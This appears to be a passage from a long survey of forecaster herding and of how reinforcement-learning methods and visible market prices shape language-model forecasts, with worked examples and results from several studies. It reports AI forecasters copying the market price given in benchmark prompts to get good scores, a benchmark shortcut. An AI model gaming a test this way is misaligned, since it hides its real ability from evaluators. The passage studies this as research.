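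β₂ was positive for all 15 variables in the survey. As a comparison, Gemmi and Valchev ran the regression on forecasts that the Federal Reserve's own staff prepare for its policy meetings. The Fed publishes these only after five years, so its economists have little reason to compete for attention. The table gives some of the results for forecasts three quarters ahead.

| Variable | Survey, β₁ | Survey, β₂ | Fed staff, β₁ | Fed staff, β₂ |
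|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | −0.34 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Industrial production | −0.59 | 0.79 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| Housing starts | −0.58 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Unemployment | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.12 | −0.10 |
| Consumer prices | −0.48 | 0.68 | −0.03 | 1.11 |
| State and local government spending | −0.83 | 0.93 | −0.60 | 0.38 |

The contrast between the Fed's staff and the survey's forecasters is strong for industrial production and housing starts and weaker elsewhere. Gemmi and Valchev treat government spending as the only exception, but the Fed's staff used the consensus on consumer prices even less than the survey's forecasters did.

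Noise could explain part of this pattern too. Suppose everyone has the same information and each forecast is an honest estimate plus a fresh random slip. This quarter's slip raises both the revision and the forecast, so β₁ is negative. Last quarter's slip also changes the revision but is unrelated to the new error, so β₂ has to cancel its effect. The two coefficients then have the same size and opposite signs. The survey's coefficients for government spending, −0.83 and 0.93, are close to that. Those for unemployment, 0.11 and 0.44, are not, so noise can't be the whole explanation. Gemmi and Valchev show that their results hold when they remove outliers, but this doesn't remove small slips. The Fed's forecasts may look better partly because a team of economists makes fewer random slips than one person.

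Forecasters neglected the last consensus more than they neglected the latest official figure for the variable itself, although both were public. This may be further evidence that they were acting strategically, because a forecaster who wants to stand out should particularly avoid the consensus, which reveals what rivals think. But forecasters may also just study new data more carefully than old surveys.

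When Gemmi and Valchev fitted a fuller version of the model, λ averaged about 0.7, which implies a very strong wish to stand out. At that value, a forecaster who expected growth of 3% and an average forecast of 2.5% would report about 4.2%. The model reproduces only part of the neglect it is meant to explain, with a β₂ of 0.13 for real GDP compared with 0.57 in the data.

If the model is right, exaggeration has made the published consensus more accurate by correcting some of the excess caution in an average of honest forecasts. By the model's estimate, the consensus for real GDP has a mean squared error of 0.78, and it would have been 1.14 if all the forecasters had been honest.

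### Anonymous and named surveys

The Philadelphia survey publishes each person's forecasts under a code number. Dean Croushore, introducing the survey in 1993, hoped this anonymity would free economists to take extreme positions without pressure to conform. Anonymity also seems a natural way to test for the effect of reputation, because forecasters who are never named have no public reputation to protect and so should not shade or exaggerate their forecasts for an audience.

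Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts were more spread out in the anonymous survey than in the named Business Week survey. The wider spread alone can't show whether anonymous forecasters reported their honest views because they felt less pressure to conform, or exaggerated their differences from the consensus more.

Many forecasters don't treat an anonymous survey differently. The European Central Bank asked members of its anonymous panel whether they prepared a new forecast for it or sent their latest existing one. According to Gemmi and Valchev, more than 90% in 2008 and more than 80% in 2013 said they sent an existing forecast. Preparing another takes work and brings them no benefit. Marinovic and colleagues add that forecasters might worry that the survey's editor would notice if their private and public numbers differed. When forecasters reuse a public forecast, any shading or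 exaggeration in it carries over to the anonymous survey.

Tom Stark made a more direct comparison in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997). He repeated Lamont's test of age on the anonymous Philadelphia survey, and the results contradicted Lamont's. Established forecasters may be bold only when their names are attached, but if American forecasters reuse their public forecasts as European ones do, their boldness should have appeared in both surveys. Stark suggests that a difference in method between the two surveys could explain both sets of results.

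In *Higher-Order Beliefs Among Professional Stock Market Forecasters*, Rangvid, Schmeling and Schrimpf show that a consensus can affect forecasts even when individual forecasts aren't published. They used answers from 453 forecasters in a German survey between 1991 and 2008. The organisers asked whether share prices would rise, fall or stay the same over the next six months, and published only the average answer. When the previous average for the US market rose by two standard deviations, a forecaster became 13.84 percentage points more likely to predict a rise. The usual probability was 38.9%.

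Rangvid and colleagues' explanation goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick. If share prices depend on what investors believe, other people's forecasts help predict prices, even when those people know nothing about the companies. In support of this, the researchers found that the effect was about 10% larger for portfolio managers and others whose pay depends on beating a market benchmark. It was also larger for young forecasters.

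The study doesn't test whether forecasters gave the consensus too much weight. Honest forecasters would also follow the average, especially if their own information was weak, as it may be for the young. The average may also reflect news that everyone has read. Although nobody published the individual answers, some forecasters may have submitted views they had already given to an employer or client.

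None of these comparisons isolates the effect of publishing forecasts with names. The surveys differ in who takes part, when they answer and what the organisers ask, and the Fed's staff differ from private forecasters in many ways besides secrecy. A better test would ask the same forecasters for new forecasts at the same time and randomly choose which ones to publish with names.

### Why the studies disagree

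Much of the disagreement between studies comes from the tests they use. Even on the same forecasts, revision tests tend to find herding while error tests tend to find exaggeration, and noise can produce both results. Gemmi and Valchev's evidence that forecasters neglect the consensus is harder to explain by noise alone, but overconfidence or inattention could still explain it.

Herding also varies with the kind of forecast. It appears most clearly in stock recommendations, which are not simple to score. When numerical forecasts will soon be checked against an outcome, there is little sign that forecasters in general shade them toward the consensus, and some sign that those competing for attention exaggerate their differences from it.

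Most findings on career stage show younger or less experienced forecasters staying closer to the consensus. This is true of inexperienced American analysts and young German forecasters, and older forecasters in the Business Week survey stray further from it. The pattern fits the theory that people are cautious until they know how good they are, and it contradicts Prendergast and Stole's prediction that beginners are bold and grow cautious. It also fits the simpler explanation that beginners have less information. The main evidence against that explanation is Lamont's finding that older forecasters were less accurate, which Stark's data did not support.

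Anonymity explains the least, mainly because so many forecasters ignore it.

### What carries over to AI forecasters

Language models don't have careers, but developers decide which ones to keep, retrain or replace. Hong and colleagues' finding on job loss is the most applicable to them because it concerns how forecasters are evaluated. If managers penalize analysts for departing from the consensus even when they are at least as accurate as their colleagues, people choosing between AI systems may do the same.

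An analyst who sees a bold colleague lose a job may become more cautious. With models, the effect would instead come from selection, like the selection effects described earlier, and would leave the surviving models closer to the consensus on average. If the developer also trains on the same preferences, the next version will also be closer to the consensus.

The findings on age have no obvious counterpart in AI models, since a model doesn't become established and then feel free to take risks, though the company that sells it might. Overconfidence and noise don't require a motive, so those explanations apply to models as much as to people.

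Researchers studying AI models can avoid some of the problems that weaken the evidence on human forecasters. They can control what information a model receives, so they can calculate the honest forecast instead of inferring it from errors. They can also test the effect of anonymity cleanly by giving a model the same question and evidence in two runs and telling it in only one of them that an evaluator will see its name and forecast beside the market price.

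Asking a model the same question many times and averaging its answers can reduce noise. Suppose a model's forecasts on the budget bills are honest on average but vary from run to run with a standard deviation of five percentage points. A single run per bill would give an error-regression slope of about +0.18, nearly as large as the slope from the winner-take-all contest described earlier. Averaging ten runs per bill would reduce the slope to about +0.02.

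## What training on outcomes does to an AI's forecasts

A language model's forecasts vary from run to run even when the evidence stays the same. Researchers who measure conformity have to average out this variation, but training on outcomes depends on it, because the training algorithm works by comparing different answers to the same question.

### One training step

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics problems. Suppose a developer applies it to the budget bill, where the market price is 30% and the honest forecast is 40%. The deadline has passed, so the developer knows the outcome, but the model's original training data end before then and its search tool returns only older articles. The model works through the question four times, finds the room booking each time, and answers 30%, 35%, 40% and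 55%.

Each answer's reward is the negative of its Brier score. The answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the text of answers with positive advantages and less likely to produce that of answers with negative ones.

| Answer | Advantage if the bill passes | Advantage if it fails | Average at a 40% chance of passing |
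|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.121 | +0.079 | −0.001 |
| 35% | −0.054 | +0.046 | +0.006 |
| 40% | +0.009 | +0.009 | +0.009 |
| 55% | +0.166 | −0.134 | −0.014 |

If the bill passes, the 55% answer gets the largest boost, although it is the furthest of the four from the honest forecast of 40%. Training corrects this only over many similar bills, 60% of which fail. On average, the 40% answer gains most and the copied price of 30% loses slightly. These average changes are tiny compared with the effect of a single outcome, so the developer needs very many questions.

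### Finding evidence and reporting it

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons a model can lose reward. The information gap is the expected loss from forecasting with only the evidence the model found instead of everything published by the forecast date. The reporting gap is the expected loss from reporting something other than the honest forecast given the evidence it found.

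For the Brier score, each gap is an average squared distance between two forecasts. A model that never looks for room bookings and reports 30% on every budget bill has an information gap of about 0.011 and no reporting gap. A model that checks every booking but reports a forecast halfway between the price and the honest forecast has no information gap and a reporting gap of about 0.003.

Ye and colleagues prove that maximizing the expected score is the same as minimizing the sum of the two gaps. Strict properness guarantees that neither gap is negative, so the best possible model finds all the relevant evidence and reports its honest forecast. If training reached that optimum, the model would neither shade nor exaggerate its forecasts.

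The proof concerns average scores over the whole range of questions, and it assumes that nothing reveals the outcome in advance. A model that trains repeatedly on the same resolved questions can memorize the answers, and its best forecast for those questions is then 0% or 100%. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by showing the model each question only once, in date order.

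Ye and colleagues' system, AlphaBet, reduced both gaps in practice. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 resolved events from Polymarket. The model searched a news archive and forecast each event on several dates before it resolved. On new events, its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. These scores are high because most of the events had several possible outcomes, and the multi-outcome Brier score adds up the squared errors for all of them. Giving every outcome the same probability scored 0.771.

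To find out where the gain came from, the researchers saved the articles that the model had found before and after training, then had both versions of the model forecast from them without searching. The untrained model's score improved by 0.016 when it read the trained model's articles instead of its own. The trained model scored 0.060 better than the untrained model when it read the untrained model's articles. Most of the improvement therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities. The trained model also scored 0.035 better with no articles, so it probably learned in part how confident to be in general.

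### How one division spoils the incentive

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so that questions with widely spread rewards don't dominate the updates. AlphaBet leaves this step out. In a forecasting task, the standard deviation depends on the outcome. For the four answers about the budget bill, it is 0.106 if the bill passes and 0.081 if it fails, so the division magnifies the advantages less if the bill passes.

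After the division, the average advantages are +0.13 for 30%, +0.14 for 35%, +0.10 for 40% and −0.36 for 55%. The shaded forecast of 35% now gets the largest boost, and even a copy of the market price gets a larger one than the honest forecast.

It looks like conformity, but the market price plays no part in the calculation. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, worked out what the division does to yes-or-no forecasts, and Ye and colleagues extended the result to questions with more outcomes. Write p for the honest probability, σ₁ for the standard deviation of the rewards if the event happens and σ₀ for the standard deviation if it doesn't. When groups are large, the division has the same effect on the update as replacing p with

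(p/σ₁) / [p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀].

Suppose the honest forecast is 70% and the model's answers cluster closely around it, with a small spread s. If the event happens, the reward is −(1 − q)² for a report of q. Near 70%, this changes by 0.6 for each unit of change in the report, so σ₁ is 0.6s. If the event doesn't happen, the reward is −q², which changes by 1.4 per unit, so σ₀ is 1.4s. The spread cancels, and the target becomes

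(0.7/0.6) / (0.7/0.6 + 0.3/1.4) = 0.845.

Training therefore pushes a model that already reports the honest 70% toward 84.5%. The logarithmic score gives the same target when the answers are close together.

The new target odds are the honest odds multiplied by the odds the model currently reports. If both are 7 to 3 (70%), the target is 49 to 9 (84.5%), as if the model had started from even odds and counted its evidence twice. Each time the reports reach the target, it rises again, to 92.7%, then 96.7%, and so on toward certainty.

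On a question with a market price of 60%, this would be exaggeration. On the budget bill, training pushes answers clustered at the honest 40% toward 31%, then 23%, and eventually zero. A researcher who tested the model early in training could mistake this for shading toward the 30% market price, but the forecast would keep falling after it passed that price. The division makes yes-or-no forecasts overconfident, wherever the consensus is. With three or more outcomes, it can also flatten a forecast or move probability from one option to another.

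### Training with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on artificial data. They created 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes", and trained a very simple model to state a probability between 1% and 99%. After training with standard GRPO, the model answered 99% for every category with a true rate above one half and 1% for every category below it. Without the division, it learned the true rates.

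Expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's forecast probabilities and how often the events happen, was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. In both cases, forecasts fell on the right side of 50% for 75% of the questions, so a developer who tracked only that measure would not have noticed the worse calibration.

The same thing happened with a real language model. Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to predict whether turning down a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. PPO and RLOO, two other training algorithms that don't use the division, also produced well-calibrated models in both experiments.

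For world events, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air both ways and compared the results after 39 training steps:

| Reward used in training | Brier score with division | Brier score without |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

Both versions with the division scored worse than the untrained model's 0.731. Unusable answers account for roughly half the gap in the first row. The version with the division gave 121 of them out of 3,188 answers, and each counted as the worst possible forecast. In the second row, one version gave 10 unusable answers and the other gave 13, so they barely affect the comparison. In both pairs, the two versions picked the right outcome about equally often, and the division mostly hurt calibration.

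Turtel and colleagues saw the same overconfidence in a model with 14 billion parameters. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at an event with the French president, the model trained with the division reasoned that the chance was almost zero, then answered exactly 0.

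Removing the division caused some of the model's answers to switch between English and Chinese or break down into fragments, so the researchers had to add penalties for gibberish.

### Using the market price as the target

Some developers train on market prices instead of outcomes because single outcomes are noisy. Levy's Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2025), illustrates the problem with a die. When a six comes up, a model that gave it the correct probability of one in six gets a poor reward, while a model that gave it 100% gets a perfect one. Levy argues that the price of a busy market is the best available estimate of the true probability, and that training on it avoids this noise.

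To measure the harm from noisy outcomes, Levy trained versions of a small model on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. The first version trained on the correct answers. For the second, Levy randomly replaced each answer with 0 or 100, so that an answer of 60 had a 60% chance of becoming 100 and a 40% chance of becoming 0. Levy rewarded the third only for formatting its answers properly.

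After 512 problems, the first version answered correctly about 75% of the time, the second about 65% and the third about 67.5%. Random outcomes were apparently no better than no information about the answers.

The comparison is unfair to training on outcomes, however, because Levy used GRPO with the division. The division only changes the size of the update when the label is a fixed number, but when the label is random it also changes the best answer, pushing a correct 60 toward 100. Levy says in a note added in October 2026 that this weakens the thesis's results on outcome training. A run with only 512 examples is also a poor test of a method that relies on averaging over many.

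Levy then trained models on the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading. Each model read a summary of the news and got a higher reward the closer its forecast was to the current market price. The measure was the logarithmic score a forecast would get on average if the price were the true probability, where lower is better. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 1.66 to 0.42. Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.62 with the same summaries.

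Levy describes this as better forecasting, but the test used market prices too. The result shows that the small model had learned to predict prices better than Claude, but not which model was better at predicting events.

A model that can't see the market price has to estimate it from the evidence rather than copy it, and the estimate can be badly wrong. In one of Levy's examples, a news summary mistakenly suggested that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had already been broken in a way that settled the question, and the model answered 100% when the market price was 0.6%.

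Training on market prices is a problem when the model has information that traders don't. If traders haven't heard about the room bookings, a contract on a budget bill passing on time costs 30 cents whether or not there is a booking. A model trained on those prices gets its best reward by answering 30% every time, so it learns that bookings don't matter. A model trained on outcomes can learn that 40% of bills with a booking pass on time, compared with 19% of the others.

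### How much noise is worth avoiding

The better target depends on how many similar questions the developer has. For a bill with a booking, the price is 10 points away from the honest forecast of 40%. A single outcome is much further away, at 0% or 100%. But the average outcome of n such bills is typically off by √(0.24/n), which falls to 10 points when n is 24. The price is therefore a better guide to the honest forecast when there are fewer than 24 similar bills, and the average outcome is better when there are more, because its error keeps shrinking while the price stays 10 points off.

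Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, reach the same conclusion in more general terms. They recommend training on outcomes for events with many close parallels and on market prices for events with few, such as US presidential elections, which happen only once every four years. They also warn that training only on market prices will make it hard for a model to outperform the market.

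A model trained on market prices may end up more accurate than a typical price if prices are too high on some questions and too low on similar ones, because training averages those errors out. Training doesn't remove errors that the prices share, so a model trained on prices that are too high for long shots will learn to overrate long shots.

Lee and colleagues also suggest training on a later market price when the outcome isn't known yet. This pulls the model much less toward the consensus at the time of the forecast. If traders hear about the room booking a week later and the price rises to 40%, a model that answered 40% at the start gets the best reward. This rewards the model for using evidence before traders do, but not for using evidence they never discover.

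### Filters and penalties for distance from the crowd

Some training methods use outcomes but limit how far the model can move from the consensus. In an early example, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4 to imitate selected forecasts. They generated 16 forecasts for each resolved question and kept those with a better Brier score than the human crowd's. They then discarded any forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's and averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's.

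They did this to prevent overconfidence. If a bill with a crowd forecast of 30% passes, every answer above 30% beats the crowd, even an overconfident 99%, and a model that imitates those answers learns to be overconfident too.

The filter removes the 99% answer, but it also affects honest disagreement. Suppose the crowd gives the budget bill a 30% chance and the model gives it 40%. If the bill passes, the model's forecast beats the crowd's and stays within the filter's limit, but it becomes 35% in the training data, halfway back to the consensus. If the model had found a reliable vote count that justified a forecast of 90%, the filter would have discarded the example. The training data would therefore contain no case in which the model was right to disagree strongly with the crowd.

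Lee and colleagues propose a softer version, in which the developer trains on outcomes but adds a penalty for distance from the market price. They suggest measuring the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The effect is easiest to see with a Brier reward and a penalty of λ times the squared distance from the price. If the honest forecast is p and the price is c, the best report is

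(p + λc) / (1 + λ).

The best report on the budget bill is 35% when λ is 1 and 38% when λ is one quarter. A logarithmic reward gives the same formula if we measure the divergence from the price to the forecast. The slope in the error regression described earlier would be −λ, and more training data would not remove it, because the model would already be maximizing the reward.

Such a penalty can still help a weak model. With λ equal to 1, the system described earlier, which misread the room booking and believed the chance was 60%, would report 45%, much closer to the honest 40%. As the model gets better at reading evidence, the same penalty starts to make its forecasts worse, so the developer would need to reduce λ over time. Lee and colleagues suggest a smaller penalty for markets with few traders, because their prices are less reliable.

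### What outcome-trained models have achieved

Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 Polymarket questions, each with news headlines from before a randomly chosen date. The reward was minus the Brier score. Their best system also trained on about 100,000 program-generated questions and combined seven forecasts for each question. It used ReMax, a relative of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

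On 1,265 later questions, the model trained on outcomes had a Brier score of 0.190, where lower is better. The model without that training scored 0.215, and OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, scored 0.202. The market price scored 0.151, so all three models would have done much better by copying it.

The researchers then simulated trading on these forecasts with a program that bought one "yes" share whenever a model's probability was above the market price and one "no" share whenever it was below, paying an extra cent per trade for costs. The program made $52 with the trained system's forecasts on shares that cost $433, a return of 12%. It made $39 with o1's forecasts and also made a profit with the untrained model's.

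A forecaster can make money this way even with a worse Brier score than the market, because the profit depends only on which side of the price each forecast falls. The trained system's forecasts were often too far from the price but on the right side of it often enough to be useful. A model that had learned to repeat the price would have had no basis for choosing a side.

Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%. On those, the system's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. On questions where the market was confident, the bets did no better than chance. The simulation also assumes that someone would have sold the shares for a cent more than the last quoted price. This may not be true in quiet markets, where the last quote can be out of date.

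The forecasting company Mantic trained a larger model, described in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. Until then, the most successful systems in forecasting tournaments had combined an ordinary language model with specialised research tools, and Mantic wanted to know whether training the model for forecasting would improve on that. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mantic used GRPO with a Brier reward to train a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 resolved yes-or-no questions, and that the model's results on a Metaculus benchmark improved notably.

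Mantic collected the research for each question before training began, as Turtel and colleagues did with their headlines. The reward could therefore improve how the model used evidence, but not how the model searched for it.

Han and colleagues built a system that also trains how a model searches, using events that haven't happened yet. Every evening it gives the model questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The model has to search the web at least once before answering. A day later, the system collects the outcomes, calculates the rewards and updates the model. Three open models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds. Because the model answers before the event happens, the outcome can't leak into the evidence it finds. However, getting feedback the next day limits training to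 questions that resolve that soon, which excludes questions about next year.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, had language models turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions with short written answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. A model with bad reasoning is right by luck half the time on yes-or-no questions but almost never on open ones, so a correct answer to an open question is better evidence of good reasoning. Because the questions didn't come from prediction markets, there was no market price to imitate, though news articles can still contain a widely shared view of what will happen.

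OpenForecaster gives an answer and the probability that it is right. Chandak and colleagues found that rewarding only correct answers harmed the model's calibration, while rewarding only a version of the Brier score discouraged it from exploring on hard questions. This is because, under that version, an honest forecaster whose best answer has a probability p of being right expects a reward of p², so improving a 5% guess to a 10% guess adds only 0.0075. If the developer adds one point for a correct answer, the same improvement adds 0.0575, and reporting p honestly still earns the highest expected reward. Chandak and colleagues used GRPO without the division, and their model with 8 billion parameters matched much larger commercial models in accuracy and calibration.

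The recipe did less well when Ye and colleagues applied it to GLM-4.5-Air. The Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on FutureX, a benchmark of future events, but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on their own Polymarket questions. The trained model also searched and read less, making 8.3 tool calls per forecast instead of 12.4. It was given the articles during training, so it was never rewarded for finding them. The scoring may also have hurt its results, because OpenForecaster gives a probability only for its preferred answer, and Ye and colleagues divided the remainder equally among the other options.

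### The missing measurement

None of these studies of outcome training reports how far the model's forecasts were from the market price before and after training. Levy's thesis compares forecasts with prices at the start and end of training, but the price was the training target, so the forecasts were bound to move closer to it.

Ye and colleagues come closest to measuring whether training on outcomes moves a model's forecasts toward the crowd's. They compared the model's logarithmic score with that of the crowd's forecast on the same date. The model's score was worse than the crowd's by 0.73 before training and by 0.40 afterwards. The gap may have narrowed because the model moved closer to the crowd's forecasts, or because it became more accurate in other ways, such as by no longer giving tiny probabilities to things that then happened.

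Even measuring the distance between the forecasts and the market price directly would not show whether training causes shading, because a model that learns to read evidence correctly can also move closer to an accurate price. The error regression would be a better test. Turtel and colleagues already have the data for it, since each of their 1,265 test questions has a market price and forecasts from both the untrained and the trained model, all for the same date. Running the regression on each set of forecasts would show whether training had moved the slope below zero, as shading would. Many of the questions are probably related, which would make the result less certain.

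A better experiment would control the evidence. A researcher could write questions like the budget bills, with a known price and a clue of known reliability, and calculate the honest forecast for each. Four copies of the same model could train on these questions: one on outcomes without the division, one on outcomes with it, one on market prices, and one on outcomes with a penalty for distance from the price. In another set of runs, the researcher could show the models the price during training. Each copy would then answer new questions many times.

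The theory makes a different prediction for each copy. The first should give the clue the weight it has in an honest forecast, while the second should become overconfident whether the price is above or below 50%. The third should ignore any clue that traders don't have. The fourth should stop short of the honest forecast by an amount the researcher can calculate in advance from λ. If the first copy also stopped short, outcome training would be producing conformity that neither the scoring rule nor the division can explain.

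## What AI forecasters do when shown the consensus

Many AI forecasters see the market price before they answer, and some repeat it. The best-documented case comes from ForecastBench, whose Tournament prompts include a price that is usually ten days old. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 market questions. Its forecasts had a median distance of 0.5 percentage points from the prices and a correlation of 0.994 with them.

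The correlation is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. Prices on the benchmark run from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, so any forecaster that stays fairly close to each one will correlate highly with them. If prices have a standard deviation of 30 points across questions, a forecaster that typically adjusts them by 3 points, for its own good reasons, has a correlation of 0.995. The exact matches and the tiny median distance are much harder to explain without copying.

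Copying the market price helped GPT-4.5 get the best score of any language model on market questions, ahead of several newer models. Copying also made progress harder to see, because a model that copies the price gets the price's score, however capable the model is. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models' Brier scores on market questions were improving by 0.015 a year when the prompt included the price and by 0.036 when it didn't. The organisers add that looking up a more recent price would have been a better shortcut than copying the one in the prompt.

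### How common copying is

Dominus counted a forecast in the 2026 entries as a copy if it was within half a percentage point of the price, the threshold the organisers used. Among the top 30, one anonymous entrant was that close on 67% of its forecasts and another on 58%, while several more were on 41% to 47%. Of the 531 sets of forecasts with enough resolved questions, 77 had a correlation with the price above 0.95, including nine above 0.99.

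Dominus warns that these figures measure resemblance, not how a system reached its answer. Outside entrants don't publish their prompts, so it is unclear whether they used the price in the question set, found a live one or arrived at a similar number independently. Independent agreement is quite likely on easy questions, since two forecasters who think an event is nearly impossible may both answer 1%. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* suggests that other entrants fetch live prices just before submitting. That is plausible, but Good Judgment sells human forecasts and offers no direct evidence.

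Dominus quotes a human superforecaster who wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." A count of forecasts that copy the market price would include this one, although the forecaster had apparently thought about it.

### How far an honest forecaster should move

Suppose a system forecasts the budget bill without seeing the market price. It starts from even odds and rises to 61% after finding the room booking. Then it sees the price of 30%. It should move 21 points toward the price, to 40%, if traders haven't heard about the booking, and all the way to 30% if they have.

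Usually the system can't tell which is true. If it considers the two cases equally likely, its honest forecast is 35%. If it were sure that traders had missed the booking, a forecast of 35% would be shading. A system relies too much on a price when it gives up information that the price lacks, whatever the size of the move.

In liquid markets, where trading is easy, an AI forecaster that sees the price should usually move a long way toward it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that the most accurate mixture of its system's forecasts and the prices in such markets gave the system's forecasts about a third of the weight. With that weighting, a system that had forecast 61% on its own would report about 40% after seeing a price of 30%.

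Trading history might help a forecaster decide how much to trust a market price. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) let a forecasting agent look up the previous 60 days of prices on Polymarket and Manifold questions. The price history seemed to add nothing to ordinary web search, perhaps because the model couldn't interpret the data.

### The same models with and without the price

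ForecastBench runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the market price in the prompt. Dominus compared 30 such runs and found that the price improved 29 of them. The median score on the Brier Index rose from 51.5, barely better than answering 50% to every question, to 68.1. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.93.

These figures convert back to Brier scores of about 0.235 without the price, 0.102 with it and 0.085 for a pure copier. The models therefore got almost nine tenths of the improvement that copying would have given them, and lost the rest by departing from the price. If those departures were uncorrelated with the price's errors, they were typically about 13 percentage points, the square root of the 0.017 gap between the models' score and the copier's. This figure is rough because Dominus calculated the copier's score on the full pool of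 questions, not only on those in the paired runs.

These models had no search tools or news. They had only the question, the price, and what they had learned in training, so they had very little reason to depart from the price, and their honest forecasts would have been close to it. The typical model relied on the price too little, and GPT-4.5's copying was probably closer to an honest response than other models' larger adjustments.

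In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on 100 events from the prediction market Kalshi, this time with news articles. On average, models scored best with both news and market data, and worst with neither. With market data alone, they scored only slightly worse than with both, but scores varied more between models.

Yang and colleagues then compared forecasts with prices on markets that resolved "yes". Most models followed the price but stayed below it as it approached 100%. Meta's Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a probability near 100% even when the price was that high, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the price. Yang and colleagues attribute this caution near 100% to the news articles, but a general tendency to forecast closer to 50% would produce the same pattern. Few markets that resolve "yes" have low prices, so the comparison provides little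 evidence about whether the same models also stayed above prices near zero.

Agents with search tools also score close to the market price. Murphy tested four on 200 ForecastBench market questions from late 2025, though two of the agents covered only half the questions. All four were given the price, and they scored between 79.5 and 83.8 on the index, while the price alone scored 81.5. These scores aren't comparable with Dominus's because the questions were easier than those in Dominus's pool. Murphy says most methods on the leaderboard rely quite heavily on the crowd's estimate.

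### Taking the price away from systems that can search

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much seeing a market price helps AI systems that can do their own research. The researchers collected resolved Polymarket questions with prices between 10% and 90% on the forecast date, which was 7 to 90 days before the outcome. A model had up to ten steps to search the web, read pages and look up economic data before submitting a probability. Filters removed pages that contained information from after the forecast date.

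They used GRPO to train a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 2,113 of these questions. Each question appeared in only one training step, in which the model made eight attempts at it. The reward was one minus the Brier score, or 0.55 if the model failed to submit an answer. They hid the market price throughout, so the model could get a good reward only by using its research and prior knowledge.

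On 265 later questions, with the price still hidden, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.254. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, and three other commercial models scored between 0.273 and 0.286. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so none of these systems did better than that when relying on its own research.

When the systems could look up the price, their Brier scores ranged from 0.186 to 0.215 (lower is better), while the price itself scored 0.189. Afifi and colleagues compared each system with itself on the same questions and found that hiding the price raised the score by 0.055 to 0.075 for the commercial models and by about 0.04 for the small model, both before and after its training.

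Nearly all of the systems' improvement over a constant 50% forecast therefore came from the price. Their own research may still have contained useful information that overconfidence obscured. Even so, a forecaster with research this weak should stay close to the price, so most of the convergence that Afifi and colleagues observed was probably honest updating.

A ranking can also depend heavily on access to the price. The trained model was the best of the group without the price, but it gained less from seeing it than the commercial models did. Subtracting 0.04 from its score leaves about 0.21, near the worst end of the range for systems with access.

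One reason may be that the model had to call a tool to see the price. In a published example, the trained model was asked whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. It had the market tools but never used them, and it answered 20%. The market was at 11%, and the meeting didn't happen.

Training also improved calibration. Expected calibration error fell by about a third with the price hidden (from 0.185 to 0.128) and, in a separate comparison, with the price available (from 0.099 to 0.065). The two hidden-price figures cover somewhat different sets of questions, because the untrained model answered only 79% of the questions and the trained model answered nearly all of them.

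Giving the untrained model the market price reduced its calibration error more than training it without the price did. But calibration is a poor test of whether a model uses a price sensibly, because a model that copies every price is exactly as well calibrated as the market. The improvement from 0.099 to 0.065 could therefore reflect better judgement, more copying or both.

### Telling a model what to do with the price

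The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the market price. *Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) studied Kalshi contracts on whether a company would say a particular word during its next earnings call. A week before the call, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 news and the transcript of the company's previous call. One version of the prompt listed the market price alongside this information, while another told the model to treat the price as a starting probability and revise it based on the text.

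| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no news or transcript | 0.264 | 0.199 |
| GPT-5.1, news and transcript | 0.199 | 0.093 |
| The same, with the price as plain text | 0.167 | 0.071 |
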